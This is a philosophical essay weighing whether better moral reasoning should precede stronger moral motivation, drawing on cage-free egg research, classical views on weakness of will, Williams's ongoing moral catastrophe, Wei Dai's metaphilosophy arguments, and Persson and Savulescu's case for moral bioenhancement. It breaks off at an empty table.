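# Should Better Moral and Philosophical Reasoning Come Before Other Moral Improvements?

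## What the question asks

Moral improvement is any change that leads people, or the institutions they run, to act better. Writers disagree about which kind of improvement should come first. Defenders of the reasoning-first view would improve moral reasoning and philosophy before other moral traits, because people who are mistaken about what is good will work hard for the wrong thing. Defenders of the motivation-first view think that people usually know well enough what they ought to do, but that selfishness, partiality towards their own group and sometimes malevolence keep them from doing it. Others hold that neither improvement achieves much without the other, or that the real problem is cooperation, since informed and well-meaning people can still produce a bad result when each acts alone. The disagreement depends partly on evidence about whether people who reason better also behave better,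 and partly on what "first" means.

### One wrong, four causes

Many egg farmers keep their hens in cages, where the birds have no room to roam and struggle to spread their wings. Suppose this is wrong. The law is slowly moving against it. In November 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the European Commission had failed in its obligation by not updating its timeline for proposing a cage ban, according to The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026). FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) describes leaked Commission plans that could give the industry another fourteen years to change over. Why does a wrong like this last so long?

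Some people do not know the facts. Caputo, Staples and colleagues, in *Do Consumers Really Know What Cage-Free Is and What It Entails?*, asked 961 American egg buyers what word came to mind for various kinds of eggs. Answers for "caged" eggs included "cruel" and "sad", while answers for "conventional" eggs included "normal" and "regular". The two names refer to the same system, so a shopper who wants to avoid caged eggs may buy them without knowing it.

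Other people know how the hens live and see nothing wrong with it, perhaps because they think a bird's suffering counts for little or nothing morally. A clearer label will not change their minds, but an argument might. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the long-term future, helps explain why people can go on failing to see this sort of wrong. People who suffered discrimination and subjugation protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens, of which humans kill some 200 million a day, can do none of those things, so they depend on someone else to notice the wrong.

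Other people agree that cages are wrong but buy the cheaper eggs anyway because they do not care enough. Caputo and colleagues asked buyers to pick the three most important and three least important of thirteen egg attributes. Price ranked first and animal welfare sixth, and more buyers put welfare among the least important attributes than among the most important. This result fits weak concern and moral blindness equally well, since a buyer who thinks hens do not matter would give the same answers.

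Finally, people may care and yet be unable to act together. In 2018, 61% of California's voters backed a ban on the sale of eggs from caged hens, although only 14% of the eggs Californians consumed were cage-free. *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025) attributes this gap to the larger effect of a ban. A shopper who pays extra for a cage-free carton changes only that carton, while a voter who backs a ban will pay the same extra but change everyone else's carton too. In the paper's model, a person buys cage-free eggs if avoiding the harm done for one carton is worth more to them than the price difference, and votes for a ban if that value, multiplied by the number of people buying caged eggs, exceeds the price difference. The same person with the same values can therefore vote for a ban and still buy caged eggs. If the price difference is two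 dollars and a thousand people buy caged eggs, someone must value avoiding the harm at more than two dollars per carton to buy cage-free eggs, but only at more than a fifth of a cent per carton to vote for the ban.

The public-good explanation is less certain. Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019), in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, sold people snacks for real money and then let them vote on banning the snacks made with caged eggs. About 80% of those who had chosen a caged-egg snack voted for the ban, as Lusk recounts in *Why don't we vote like we shop?*. Clearer information about the eggs explained a little of this gap between buying and voting. But the gap was larger in groups of about five than in groups of about fifty, the reverse of what the public-good explanation predicts. (The predicted difference is not huge. In the formula of Vukina and colleagues,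 the gap is proportional to N/(1+N), where N is the number of caged-egg buyers, which gives 0.75 for three buyers and 0.97 for thirty.) Lusk is left with the possibility that people have more selfish preferences in a shop than in a voting booth. If so, much of what looks like failed cooperation is weak motivation.

So the purchase of the same carton can have any of four causes, each with a different remedy. Labels and reporting address missing facts, argument addresses moral blindness, some change in what people care about addresses indifference, and a law or an agreement addresses failed cooperation. Even in a case that economists have studied closely, we cannot tell from behaviour alone which remedy would help most.

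### Abilities and motives

*Moral capacity* is the ability to find out what is right or good. It includes judgement and openness to argument as well as reasoning. For example, a visitor might ask a farmer why a dog's pain counts and a hen's does not. A farmer who finds no good answer, and so has second thoughts about keeping hens in cages, is using this ability.

*Philosophical competence* is the ability to reach correct or well-founded answers to questions that have no agreed method of solution. One such question is whether it is good to create a hen whose life will be only slightly better than no life at all. Experiments cannot settle this, and specialists in population ethics, the field that compares outcomes containing different numbers of individuals, still disagree about it.

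*Moral motivation* is how strongly someone is moved to do what they judge right, rather than what serves themselves or their group. A shopper who thinks cages are wrong and pays the extra two dollars to avoid them when nobody is looking has a fair amount of it. It differs somewhat from altruism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* defines by an ultimate desire (one that serves no further desire) for another person's well-being. A father who bribes a school to admit his daughter may be acting from pure altruism towards her, while a wish to do one's duty is a moral motive but not, in this sense, an altruistic one. Bad motives aren't always selfish either. Bishop Joseph Butler noted in the eighteenth century that revenge can make people want another person to be harmed, a desire that is neither self-interested nor for anyone's good.

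Moral motives also differ in what they are directed at. Forethought uses the example of Alice, who wants to do some particular thing, such as helping the poor, and believes that it is best. If she would carry on unchanged after learning that something else was better, she is aiming at the good *de re*, meaning a particular thing she takes to be good. If she would switch, she is aiming at the good *de dicto*, meaning whatever is in fact good. Two campaigners against cages may act alike until both become convinced that their time would do more good against malaria, at which point only the one aiming at the good *de dicto* would change jobs.

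The distinction matters because new moral knowledge has to affect what people do somehow, and a de dicto motive is an obvious way for that to happen. (Forethought includes this motive in its definition of "WAM-convergence", in which most people with power reach the right moral view and act on it.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) sets out an objection from the philosopher Michael Smith, who calls it "a fetish or moral vice" to care only about doing what is right as such. Smith thinks a good person cares directly about justice or a friend's welfare, and comes to care directly about new things when their judgement changes. David Copp and Sigrun Svavarsdóttir reply that one person can have both kinds of concern. Someone may comfort a friend without thinking of duty and still have a standing desire to be moral, which motivates them when they change their mind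 about what is right. That reply seems right, and it greatly weakens the objection, which was aimed at people who care about nothing except doing what is right.

### "Before" and "instead of"

The claim that reasoning should come before motivation may mean that reasoning is a prerequisite, and that stronger motivation does no good, or does harm, until reasoning reaches a certain level. It may mean only that work on reasoning should start first. A funder could start on philosophy this decade and on selfishness the next because philosophy takes longer to produce results, without assuming that either depends on the other. Or it may mean that additional resources, such as the next million dollars or the next hundred researchers, would do the most good if they went to reasoning. Reasoning would then be the *binding constraint*, the factor whose improvement would now do most to make the outcome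 better.

Something can come first in one of these senses but not in another. Literacy is a prerequisite for using an egg label, but where every shopper can already read, the next dollar should go elsewhere. The philosophers Persson and Savulescu argue that improvements to people's moral traits (moral enhancement) should accompany improvements to their intelligence (cognitive enhancement). That is a claim about timing, and it leaves open how to divide the money.

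"Instead of" is a much stronger claim. It means that improving reasoning would make work on motivation unnecessary, or at least not worth the effort. Someone can accept that reasoning comes before motivation in every sense just given and still expect to need both. The stronger claim also requires a belief about how knowledge produces action.

### Whether knowing is enough

Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether people who know what is best will do it. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates rejects the common opinion that passion or pleasure can drag a man's knowledge about like a slave. He argues that people who give in to pleasure lack knowledge of measurement, so they give a nearer, smaller good more weight than a greater one, and that no one willingly goes after what he thinks evil. Aristotle, in Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, objects that this "plainly contradicts the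 observed facts", but he keeps part of Socrates' view. He says that a man in the grip of appetite has his knowledge only as a sleeper or a drunk has it, and can recite the right principle the way a drunk recites verses of Empedocles. Hume goes furthest from Socrates in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature*. He argues that reason alone can never move the will, and that it "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". On his account, reason discovers what causes what, and desire moves us to act. Reason still has a large role, because correcting a belief can change a desire. A man who longs for a fruit, for example, stops longing for it once someone convinces him that it tastes bad.

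On Socrates' view, teaching shoppers about the hens is enough. On Aristotle's, they must also have the lesson in mind when they reach for the carton. On Hume's, facts about cages will move only shoppers who already have some desire or sympathy that the facts can engage.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) discusses modern versions of this dispute. R. M. Hare held that anyone who really judges that they ought to do something, and can do it, does it. He explained apparent exceptions as people who either have an irresistible urge or say "ought" but mean only that others would say so. Donald Davidson argued that a person can judge one act better, all things considered, and still freely and intentionally do another. Ordinary experience seems to support Davidson. In J. L. Austin's example, a diner at a college table quite calmly helps himself to two portions of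 ice cream, perhaps against his principles.

A related disagreement is over whether moral judgement itself motivates. *Internalists* hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act right without feeling at least some motivation to do it, though depression, weakness of will or a stronger desire can defeat that motivation. *Externalists* hold that the connection is contingent, because a judgement motivates people only if they also have a suitable desire. Their usual example is the amoralist, who sincerely judges that cages are wrong and is entirely unmoved. Internalists answer that such a person either does not grasp the concept of wrongness or is not sincere.

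Internalism gives the reasoning-first view limited support, because it guarantees only some motivation to act on a moral judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that contemporary philosophers on both sides of the debate decline to say how much. A motive too weak to outweigh a two-dollar price difference would still be consistent with internalism.

What counts as better moral reasoning also depends on whether there are moral truths to find. *Moral realists* hold that moral judgements can be true or false and that some are true, so a person's moral beliefs can be more or less accurate. *Anti-realists* deny this. J. L. Mackie thought that moral claims are false because they describe objective values that do not exist, while noncognitivists think that moral claims express desires or similar attitudes. An anti-realist can still want people to reason better about morality, but has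 to mean something else by it, such as making fewer factual errors and contradictions, or reaching views that they would keep after long reflection.

### An illustrative model

A small model, invented purely for illustration and with no source in the literature, shows how much depends on the way capacity and motivation combine. Let

value = accuracy × motivation

where accuracy runs from −1 (taking good for bad and bad for good) through 0 (no better than chance) to 1, and motivation runs from 0 to 1. Someone with accuracy 0.2 and motivation 0.1 produces a value of 0.02. Doubling accuracy gives 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, and doubling motivation gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Motivation is the lower factor, and that earns it no automatic priority.

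Equal absolute increases, unlike equal proportional ones, favour the lower factor: adding 0.1 to motivation brings the value to 0.04, while adding 0.1 to accuracy brings it only to 0.03. But the formula leaves out the resources each increase takes, and there is no reason to expect these to be equal. From this starting point, a small increase in accuracy is the better choice if it takes less than half the resources of an equal increase in motivation.

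If accuracy is −0.2 and motivation is 0.1, the value is −0.02, and doubling motivation doubles the harm to −0.04. Here accuracy is a prerequisite, because no increase in motivation helps until accuracy rises above zero. But this result depends on allowing accuracy, and not motivation, to be negative. If motivation can also be negative, as it might be in a malevolent person who wants to bring about what is bad, then accuracy of 0.2 and motivation of −0.1 again give −0.02, and doubling accuracy doubles the harm. Aristotle records a sophistic puzzle that fits the remaining combination, in which both are negative and the value is positive. A man mistakes good for evil, then through weakness does the opposite of what he judges, and so does good.

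A different formula makes value the smaller of the two factors. With accuracy 0.2 and motivation 0.1, the value is 0.1, and raising accuracy, even to 1, does not change it. Raising motivation increases the value, but only up to 0.2, where accuracy becomes the binding constraint. This formula assumes that the factors cannot make up for each other at all, whereas under the product, a person who is half as motivated can do equal good by being twice as accurate.

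Using either formula also means assuming that one factor can change while the other stays fixed, which Socrates would deny. Suppose that motivation is always half of accuracy. If accuracy again starts at 0.2 and motivation at 0.1, doubling accuracy also doubles motivation, and the value rises from 0.02 to 0.08. A link that strong would be a powerful reason to start with reasoning, but whether one exists is an empirical question. Neither formula covers the Californian who sees the wrong, minds it, and still buys the caged eggs because one carton makes no difference. For that person, the value depends on a third quantity, what the other buyers do.

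## The case for putting moral reasoning and philosophy first

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and cryptocurrency, has long argued for versions of the reasoning-first view, and some academic philosophers accept parts of it. The case has four premises.

1. How well the long-term future goes depends on the answers to philosophical questions that nobody has settled.
2. Wanting to do good does not supply the answers.
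3. People who are strongly motivated and wrong about what is good can do enormous harm.
4. Better reasoning would also show which other human traits need changing, and in which direction.

Even if all of this is true, reasoning should come first only if extra effort could improve it. Some of Dai's critics suspect that philosophy, though important, can absorb money for centuries without producing results.

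### Questions that good will does not answer

Suppose a civilisation able to settle other planets can create either ten billion people with excellent lives, each with a welfare of 100, or twenty trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, each with a welfare of 0.1. Total welfare is then one trillion in the small population and two trillion in the large one, so anyone who thinks more total welfare is better must prefer the large one. Derek Parfit, who made such cases famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), called this the repugnant conclusion.

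Judging by average welfare avoids this conclusion, since an average of 100 is higher than one of 0.1. But in a world where everyone is in agony at −100, adding a billion people at −90 raises the average, which counts as an improvement. Another approach is to call an outcome worse only if it is worse for someone who would exist either way, but then it is hard to explain why it is wrong to deliberately create a person whose life will be nothing but pain. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that several conditions on a theory of population cannot all be met, though each looks hard to give up.

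Two planners who want only to do good could therefore disagree about which population to create. Each would think the other was wasting at least half of what they could have achieved. Making both of them more altruistic would not bring them closer to agreement, and might make them fight harder.

Digital minds, meaning computer systems that have experiences, raise a similar difficulty, if they are possible. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a page of short notes on the discussion site LessWrong, Dai observes that treating AI systems well may depend on understanding consciousness, a notoriously hard problem. Even if we knew that a program had experiences, we would still have to work out which of them were bad for it. One participant in the discussion proposed that an experience is worse than nothing if it includes a preference to be dead or never to have been born. Someone replied that evolution might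 have given creatures a wish to live even if their lives contain more bad than good. Another participant described a hero with an awful life who stays alive only to relieve the suffering of others. A kind person running a billion copies of a program would need more than kindness to know whether to switch them off.

*My position on "AI welfare"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for waiting. It claims that near-term AI suffering is negligible compared with the stakes of the far future (10^20 against 10^60), and that there will be plenty of time to study digital minds before anyone sets the goals of the self-replicating probes that would settle space. The post accepts that somebody will eventually need the answers, so it disagrees with Dai about when they will be needed. It also assumes that the people who set the goals will use the time they have.

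### Sincere wrongdoers

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Evan Williams (2015) asks us to suppose that some Nazis, because of the lives they had led, sincerely believed they were improving the human condition. Their sincerity might reduce the punishment they deserved, but Williams thinks their lives would still have been spectacular moral failures. He also thinks it matters little whether such a mistake is moral or factual. An antisemite who thinks genocide is a just punishment for rejecting Jesus is working towards the same catastrophe as one who thinks all Jews belong to a conspiracy against civilisation.

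Williams refers to Jonathan Bennett's 1974 essay *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, which gives a real example. Bennett reads Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, as a man who felt some ordinary sympathy for his victims but overrode it because he thought duty required him to. A weaker sense of duty would have made Himmler less dangerous. Mark Twain's Huck Finn, by contrast, fails to act on his sense of duty. He believes that helping Jim escape from slavery is stealing from Jim's owner and resolves to turn him in, but cannot bring himself to do it. In the product model, both have negative accuracy, so more moral motivation does more harm.

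Bennett's examples only partly support putting philosophy first, though. Huck never reasons his way out of his mistake. His sympathy saves Jim while his moral principles are still wrong, and Bennett recommends that people check their principles against their sympathies. A defender of the reasoning-first view can count such checks as part of good moral judgement, but then moral capacity includes a good deal of feeling.

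Partiality best illustrates the premise about other traits. A programme to make people less partial has to decide how partial they ought to be. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce, tend to think it is a fault to spend more on your own child's education than on saving a stranger's child from malaria. Many other philosophers think that a parent with no special concern for their own child has something wrong with them. A programme that started before anyone had settled this could push people in the wrong direction. Sadism is different because people don't need a theory of ethics to know that there should be less of it.

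Better thinking may also help us find ways to improve people morally. Persson and Savulescu warn that cognitive enhancement would speed up science and so give a malicious minority new ways to do great harm. Elizabeth Fenton, an ethicist, replies that the same scientific progress could make it possible to improve people morally to a dramatic degree, which would reduce the danger from that minority. Her reply supports improving thinking first only if the moral improvements come before the new ways to do harm, which is not guaranteed.

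### The catastrophe nobody has noticed

Most people would agree that past societies got important moral questions wrong. Williams argues that ours probably does too, even if we cannot say which ones. Williams defines a moral catastrophe as large-scale wrongdoing that is serious (closer to death or slavery than to insult) and for which much of society shares responsibility.

One of the two arguments is inductive. Almost every society we know of oppressed people because of their race, sex, religion or parentage, treated foreigners as a resource, or routinely tortured prisoners, and many of those responsible thought well of themselves. The Romans were proud of giving up human sacrifice while they still crucified people and kept slaves. Williams's own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted. Williams argues that our generation is probably getting some things wrong too,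 because a generation that gets everything right will most likely have parents who got nearly everything right, and our parents did not.

Williams admits that he has only an impression, not a historian's finding, that many past wrongdoers were sincere. Even if he is right, sincerity does not rule out self-interest. A slave-owner who honestly believed in slavery also lived off it, and may have believed in it for that reason. If so, past blind spots also reflect selfishness, and they support the motivation-first view as well.

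The other argument is disjunctive. A society can go wrong in so many ways that it will probably go wrong in at least one. It might be mistaken about who matters morally, how severely to punish, or how much it owes to the world's poor or to future generations. Williams's threshold is a wrong comparable to victimising about a million people a year, roughly the rate at which Jews were killed in the Holocaust. If pigs are a hundredth as conscious as humans, and killing is wrong in proportion to the victim's consciousness, slaughtering a hundred million pigs a year in the United States meets that threshold. If human fetuses have the same right to life as adults, abortion meets it too. And if neither pigs nor fetuses matter, American culture may be wrongly pressing a million or so women a year to continue accidental pregnancies that greatly disrupt their own plans.

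Suppose we are 95% confident, on each of fifteen independent questions, that our society is not committing a catastrophe. Then we should be about 46% confident (0.95^15) that it is committing none of the fifteen, which leaves a 54% chance of at least one. Williams thinks these figures are conservative, partly because some of the possible mistakes exclude each other. For example, we cannot be punishing the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all fifteen excluded each other, the chance of at least one would be 75% (15 × 5%).

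The possible mistakes could also be correlated, which would lower the chance that at least one is real. Suppose there is a 50% chance that moral catastrophes are impossible, perhaps because there are no moral truths, and that otherwise each of the fifteen has a 10% chance of being real. Each still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one is real falls to half of 1 − 0.9^15, or about 40%. That is lower than Williams's figure, but still far too high to ignore.

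*The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, a LessWrong post that endorses Williams's paper and borrows its title, drew a relativist objection from a reader. People in a hundred years may condemn the society of 2025, the reader argued, but they will be judging it from their own point of view, and no point of view is the true one. Williams assumes moral realism and writes for people who share that assumption. But even an anti-realist has a reason to do more thinking now if it would lead us to give up some of our present practices.

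Williams recommends treating intellectual progress as an urgent moral priority, and also saving resources and staying flexible so that society can change course quickly once it finds its mistake. Precautions can reduce some of the risk. For example, someone unsure whether animals matter can stop eating them. But with abortion, guarding against one possible mistake makes the opposite mistake more likely, so society has to find out which one is real.

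### Dai's argument from philosophical difficulty

In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), a short LessWrong essay, Dai starts from the claim that a good long-term future requires right answers to many hard philosophical questions, and asks how that could happen in a world with advanced AI. Dai lists five ways, assuming that nothing else goes wrong with the AI:

1. People solve all the important philosophical problems in advance and program the solutions into the AI.
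2. People solve metaphilosophy, in the sense of understanding philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that into the AI.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or uses simulations of humans to do it.
4. Everyone agrees to stop technological progress after AI arrives but before humanity settles space, and people spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy, perhaps with help from AI.
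5. AI systems accept correction from their users. Enough users care about getting philosophy right, and their AI systems protect them and their share of the universe's resources until they find the answers.

Each approach has an obvious obstacle. Philosophers have worked on some of the problems for more than two thousand years, and nobody has a theory of philosophical reasoning to program into an AI. An AI that learned from humans could also learn their errors. A worldwide halt would need more cooperation than humanity has ever managed. Users would have to keep their own judgement while surrounded by persuasive machines. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that people who are poor at philosophy would often wrongly "correct" an AI on important matters.

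Dai concludes that something will probably go wrong along any of these routes, which is a weaker claim than that humanity must solve philosophy or perish. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) likewise accepts some versions of the thought that AI alignment is hard because philosophy is hard, but rejects the idea that we need AI systems we would trust as dictators of the universe. Some of Dai's routes also depend on more than reasoning. The worldwide halt depends on cooperation, and the last route depends on how many users care about philosophy, which is partly a matter of motivation.

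Of the five, Dai has put the most effort into metaphilosophy, because philosophy has no equivalent of mathematical proof. Mathematicians agree well enough on what a proof is that a computer can check one line by line. In philosophy, arguments draw objections and then replies, and nobody knows how many rounds it takes before a conclusion is safe. If every move allows three answers, ten rounds produce 3^10, or 59,049, lines of argument, and people have to use judgement to choose which to follow. Dai points out that philosophers who have read the same literature still come to opposite conclusions. With a theory of good philosophical reasoning, we could tell which of them to believe, or at least when to stop. We could also tell whether an AI system was any good at philosophy, and Dai doubts that AI systems will be by default.

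Hardly anyone works on metaphilosophy. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai describes moving from science to the philosophy of science, then to probability theory, decision theory and finally metaphilosophy. At each step, something like 90 to 99% of the people who had shared Dai's interests did not follow. Four people Dai knows in AI safety all had reasons for not working on the subject. One expected the first advanced AI to make it possible to copy human minds into computers, and would leave the philosophy to the copies. Another had an unpublished idea for making AI competent at philosophy but was too busy to discuss it. A third kept the subject in the back of their mind, and the last thought it important but was better at something else. Elsewhere Dai compares an AI company that employs no professional philosophers to a company that tries to build a fusion reactor with engineers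 but no physicists. Dai would rather philosophers first made the problems understandable to AI researchers and people in power than tried to solve them directly, which is very hard.

### The long reflection

The worldwide halt on Dai's list is a version of what the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill call the *long reflection*. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord imagines humanity first making itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, then taking as long as it needs to work out what future would be best, and only then trying to achieve it. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that longer-lasting decisions deserve more thought. People spend a few minutes choosing where to have a two-hour dinner and months choosing a career, so a civilisation that might last millions of years could reasonably spend centuries deciding what to do with them.

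Ord and MacAskill picture people avoiding irreversible decisions while they reflect. The economist Robin Hanson called this a "crazy bad idea" in the title of a 2021 blog post. He replies that most irreversible change comes from many people making small choices that push in the same direction, and that within a few decades the results are too deep to undo in practice. Cars reshaped cities, for example, without anyone deciding that they should. To prevent changes like that for centuries, the world would need a far stronger and more intrusive government than it would need to prevent nuclear war. Such a government might also refuse to let the reflection end, or reward the philosophers who reached convenient conclusions.

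This is a serious objection to stopping all irreversible change. It is weaker against a narrower proposal, in which people keep inventing, trading and changing their customs, and delay only a few steps such as dividing up other star systems or fixing the values of a ruling AI. MacAskill thinks a full long reflection is unlikely anyway, and suggests aiming for a "morally exploratory world", with institutions that make better moral views more likely to win over time. He admits that even this involves a paradox, because a society has to lock in some institutions, such as free speech, to prevent a worse lock-in of values. But a few fixed rules about speech and government are much less drastic than Hanson's world government.

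### Ability, or status?

In comments written in 2025 and 2026, Dai doubts that even good institutions would be enough. Designing a debate so that the better arguments win requires knowing which arguments are better, and people disagree strongly about that. Dai also thinks that the vast majority of people lack both the raw cognitive capacity and a reasonable philosophical tradition to draw on, so reflecting on their values may not improve them. Dai sees no way around this without a breakthrough in metaphilosophy that is convincing enough for everyone to accept.

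In the comments, Dai also offers a rather different diagnosis, that morality is largely a *status game* in which people profess and act on values partly to gain standing in their group. Someone may gain far more status by publicly backing a popular cause than by finding the flaw in its plan. Talking about this openly tends to lower one's status, so people avoid the subject, and Dai thinks the problem may be unfixable however much progress philosophy makes. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, a 2026 interview with Dai, also discusses how status games distort morally important decisions.

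This sounds much more like a problem with motives than with ability. Dai has said that most people do not care about working out what is right by careful reasoning. In an earlier exchange, Dai wondered whether good intentions might mostly be a front that people put up, often unconsciously. Dai allowed that some real altruism must exist, since otherwise nobody would believe claims of it. But Dai suspected that few people would search hard for flaws in their own altruistic plans, or give up power they had taken for supposedly temporary purposes. On that account, much bad reasoning is a symptom of weak moral motivation, since people who really wanted to do good would check whether they were doing it.

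Still, Dai would rather change what earns people status than try to make them less selfish. Dai doubts that people can come to care much less about status, and fears that it would do harm if they did, because a good deal of ordinary morality depends on that concern. Dai claims to be as interested in status as anyone, and gives the credit to a community whose members gain it by pointing out others' careless reasoning. A group that admires doubt could reason better without its members becoming more altruistic.

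Dai's favourite bad example is the plan to race to build a friendly AI before someone built an unfriendly one. According to Dai, the plan came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, and Dai argued against it from the beginning. Dai thinks it helped to inspire today's race between AI companies, and blames both careless strategy and a status game that rewards people for heroically saving the world. More altruism might not have prevented this mistake, but a stronger wish to find out whether the plan was wrong might have. That wish is close to the de dicto motive. The reasoning-first view can perhaps do without general benevolence at the start, but it needs some people who want to know when they are mistaken, so it cannot replace work on motivation entirely.

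### Objections

If humans are as bad at philosophy as Dai thinks, they have a reason to choose plans that need little of it. Rules of thumb such as protecting free speech, opposing conquest and preserving democracy have served people well even when they had no theory of why the rules worked. Dai's own interim advice, to keep humanity's options open until it knows what is worth doing, leads to much the same rules. Dai replies that rules of thumb worked when the world changed slowly and people could learn from their mistakes. In a fast-changing world, some decisions may have to be right the first time, and people will need to think those through rather than rely on rules inherited from slower times.

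The reply holds for decisions that humanity gets only one chance to make, but it does not show that philosophy would handle them any better. A first attempt by people who are bad at philosophy may well be worse than following an old rule, so it makes sense to use the old rules to postpone such decisions wherever possible and to study philosophy in the meantime.

History also poses a problem for the reasoning-first view. Humanity has dealt with many large problems without much philosophical skill, and Dai's short list of cases where such skill had helped included economists' influence on policy, the game theory of nuclear deterrence, and philosophers' growing willingness to admit moral uncertainty. Economics is the strongest of these, but it is now mostly a science. The nuclear example is doubtful, because John von Neumann, the founder of game theory, was aggressive towards the Soviet Union,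 and deterrence theory may have given both sides an excuse to build more weapons. The clearest successes, such as the theory of probability, came when philosophers turned a question into mathematics. That might be a reason to look for more questions that can be treated this way, though nobody has yet managed it for the value of creating new people.

Philosophy has also done harm. Educated elites have often been the keenest believers in destructive ideologies, while everyone else took them less seriously. Dai blames careless philosophy for disasters such as social Darwinism and revolutions guided by bad theory. Dai also accepts that a little philosophical thinking may leave people worse off than none, and so does not urge people at random to take it up. But careless philosophers generally think they are being careful, so unless we can tell the difference beforehand, everyone who is advised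 to be more careful will believe they have followed the advice. This is a strong objection to teaching everyone philosophy in a hurry, but it supports metaphilosophy if we could use it to work out what care consists of.

In a comment on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, someone who was building a company at the time described the concept as "hopelessly broad", because thinking hard enough about any problem leads to it. The commenter argued that people reason badly over long abstract chains and need regular contact with reality, so those who want to understand the human condition should build institutions and try to persuade others, just as physicists build particle accelerators to test their ideas. When Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify, the commenter replied that acting in the world had helped with everything from practical decisions to understanding their own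 values. That may well be true, but people can't learn from running a company whether twenty trillion barely tolerable lives are better than ten billion excellent ones.

The same commenter doubted there is any right way to do philosophy, and suggested that people may just be making things up from their habits and surroundings. Dai thought this possible and wished more people would study it. Another participant argued that if there is no right way to reason about such questions, we cannot leave the choice to a cleverer machine in the hope that it will discover one, so people need to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before they hand anything over. The first commenter called this reasonable, but thought the best way to act on it was to gain time through better coordination.

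A more practical version of the complaint is that a programme with no defined end can be used to justify anything. If humanity must solve metaphilosophy before it builds advanced AI, and nobody can say what a solution would look like, a defender can keep asking for a pause forever. Some critics add that philosophy and politics together might secure 80 or 90% of the future's possible value, and that the rest is not worth an indefinite delay. That estimate is a philosophical judgement, since somebody who is wrong about population ethics may be wrong about what the 90% consists of.

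How strong the case must be depends on what it is supposed to justify. When almost nobody works on a subject, even a modest chance of finding something useful justifies paying for a few full-time researchers, and some people who object to the breadth of Dai's programme accept this. A long pause would be a vastly greater sacrifice, and justifying it requires an argument about deadlines. Dai estimates that metaphilosophy may take at least several decades, judging by the slow progress of metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics. A participant in that discussion suggests a more useful requirement, which is that we understand enough to take a particular step by the time we take it, even if the whole field is unfinished. Digital minds are probably the best example, because a company could create billions of them before anyone knew whether they could suffer.

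## The case for putting moral motivation first

Defenders of the motivation-first view think the gravest dangers come from weak moral motivation rather than ignorance. A company, for example, could know for certain that its programs suffer and keep running them because they make money. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu gave their best-known argument for the view in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008) and expanded it in a book, *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They argue that technology now allows people to end all worthwhile life on Earth, while human altruism and sense of justice have barely changed since people lived in small bands. They conclude that making people cleverer without making them morally better adds to the danger.

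*On the uneasy alliance between moral bioenhancement and utilitarianism* explains that they use "a sense of justice" to mean a desire to do what one thinks is just. So both of the traits they want to strengthen are motives. They would use moral education for this, but doubt that it is enough. They also want research into drugs, genetic changes and other biomedical methods, which they call *moral bioenhancement*.

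### Harming and helping

Persson and Savulescu's first premise in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) is that it is much easier to do great harm than an equal amount of good. They point out that most drivers who live in a city could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but very few of them will get a chance today to save several lives.

They were answering the bioethicist John Harris, who finds the premise totally implausible. *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (Harris, 2010) describes a passenger, Jasper Schuringa, who threw himself on a man trying to set off a bomb on a flight to Detroit in December 2009 and probably saved all 290 people on board. Harris adds that a nurse could give 32 children polio vaccine on sugar lumps in about the time a gunman at Virginia Tech took to kill 32 people.

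Persson and Savulescu reply that people can save a life only when it is already in danger, while killing has no such requirement. They also compare eradicating smallpox, which killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century, with starting a new epidemic of it. Even after scientists had discovered a vaccine, the World Health Organization needed ten years of work in every country that still had the disease to eradicate it. Someone who released a modified strain in the world's major airports could start an epidemic much faster and with less medical knowledge.

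That seems a good answer to Harris. Another of their arguments is weaker. They claim that saving one life does less good than taking one does harm, because killing is enough to deprive a person of their whole future, while a rescue is only one of countless things the person needs to have it. But in the same paper they define a benefit as how much better off an act leaves someone than they would have been without it. By that definition, if a swimmer would have drowned today but is rescued and lives another forty good years, the rescue is worth forty good years to her, which is as much as a murderer would have taken.

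The asymmetry is clearest in the most extreme case. Persson and Savulescu use the term *Ultimate Harm* for an act that makes worthwhile life on this planet impossible forever. A large nuclear war might do that. Nobody can guarantee worthwhile life forever, because an asteroid or another war could still end it.

### One in a million

In the mid-twentieth century, only a few governments had weapons that could destroy the world. Persson and Savulescu expect "perhaps millions" of people to gain such power this century, through biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism. They also assume that some of those people are bound to want to use it.

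Suppose a share *p* of people would cause a catastrophe if they could, and *N* people can. If their characters are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of the *N* would do it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The shares below are invented for illustration.

| People able to cause a catastrophe | One in a million would | One in two million would | One in a hundred million would |
|---|---|---|---|
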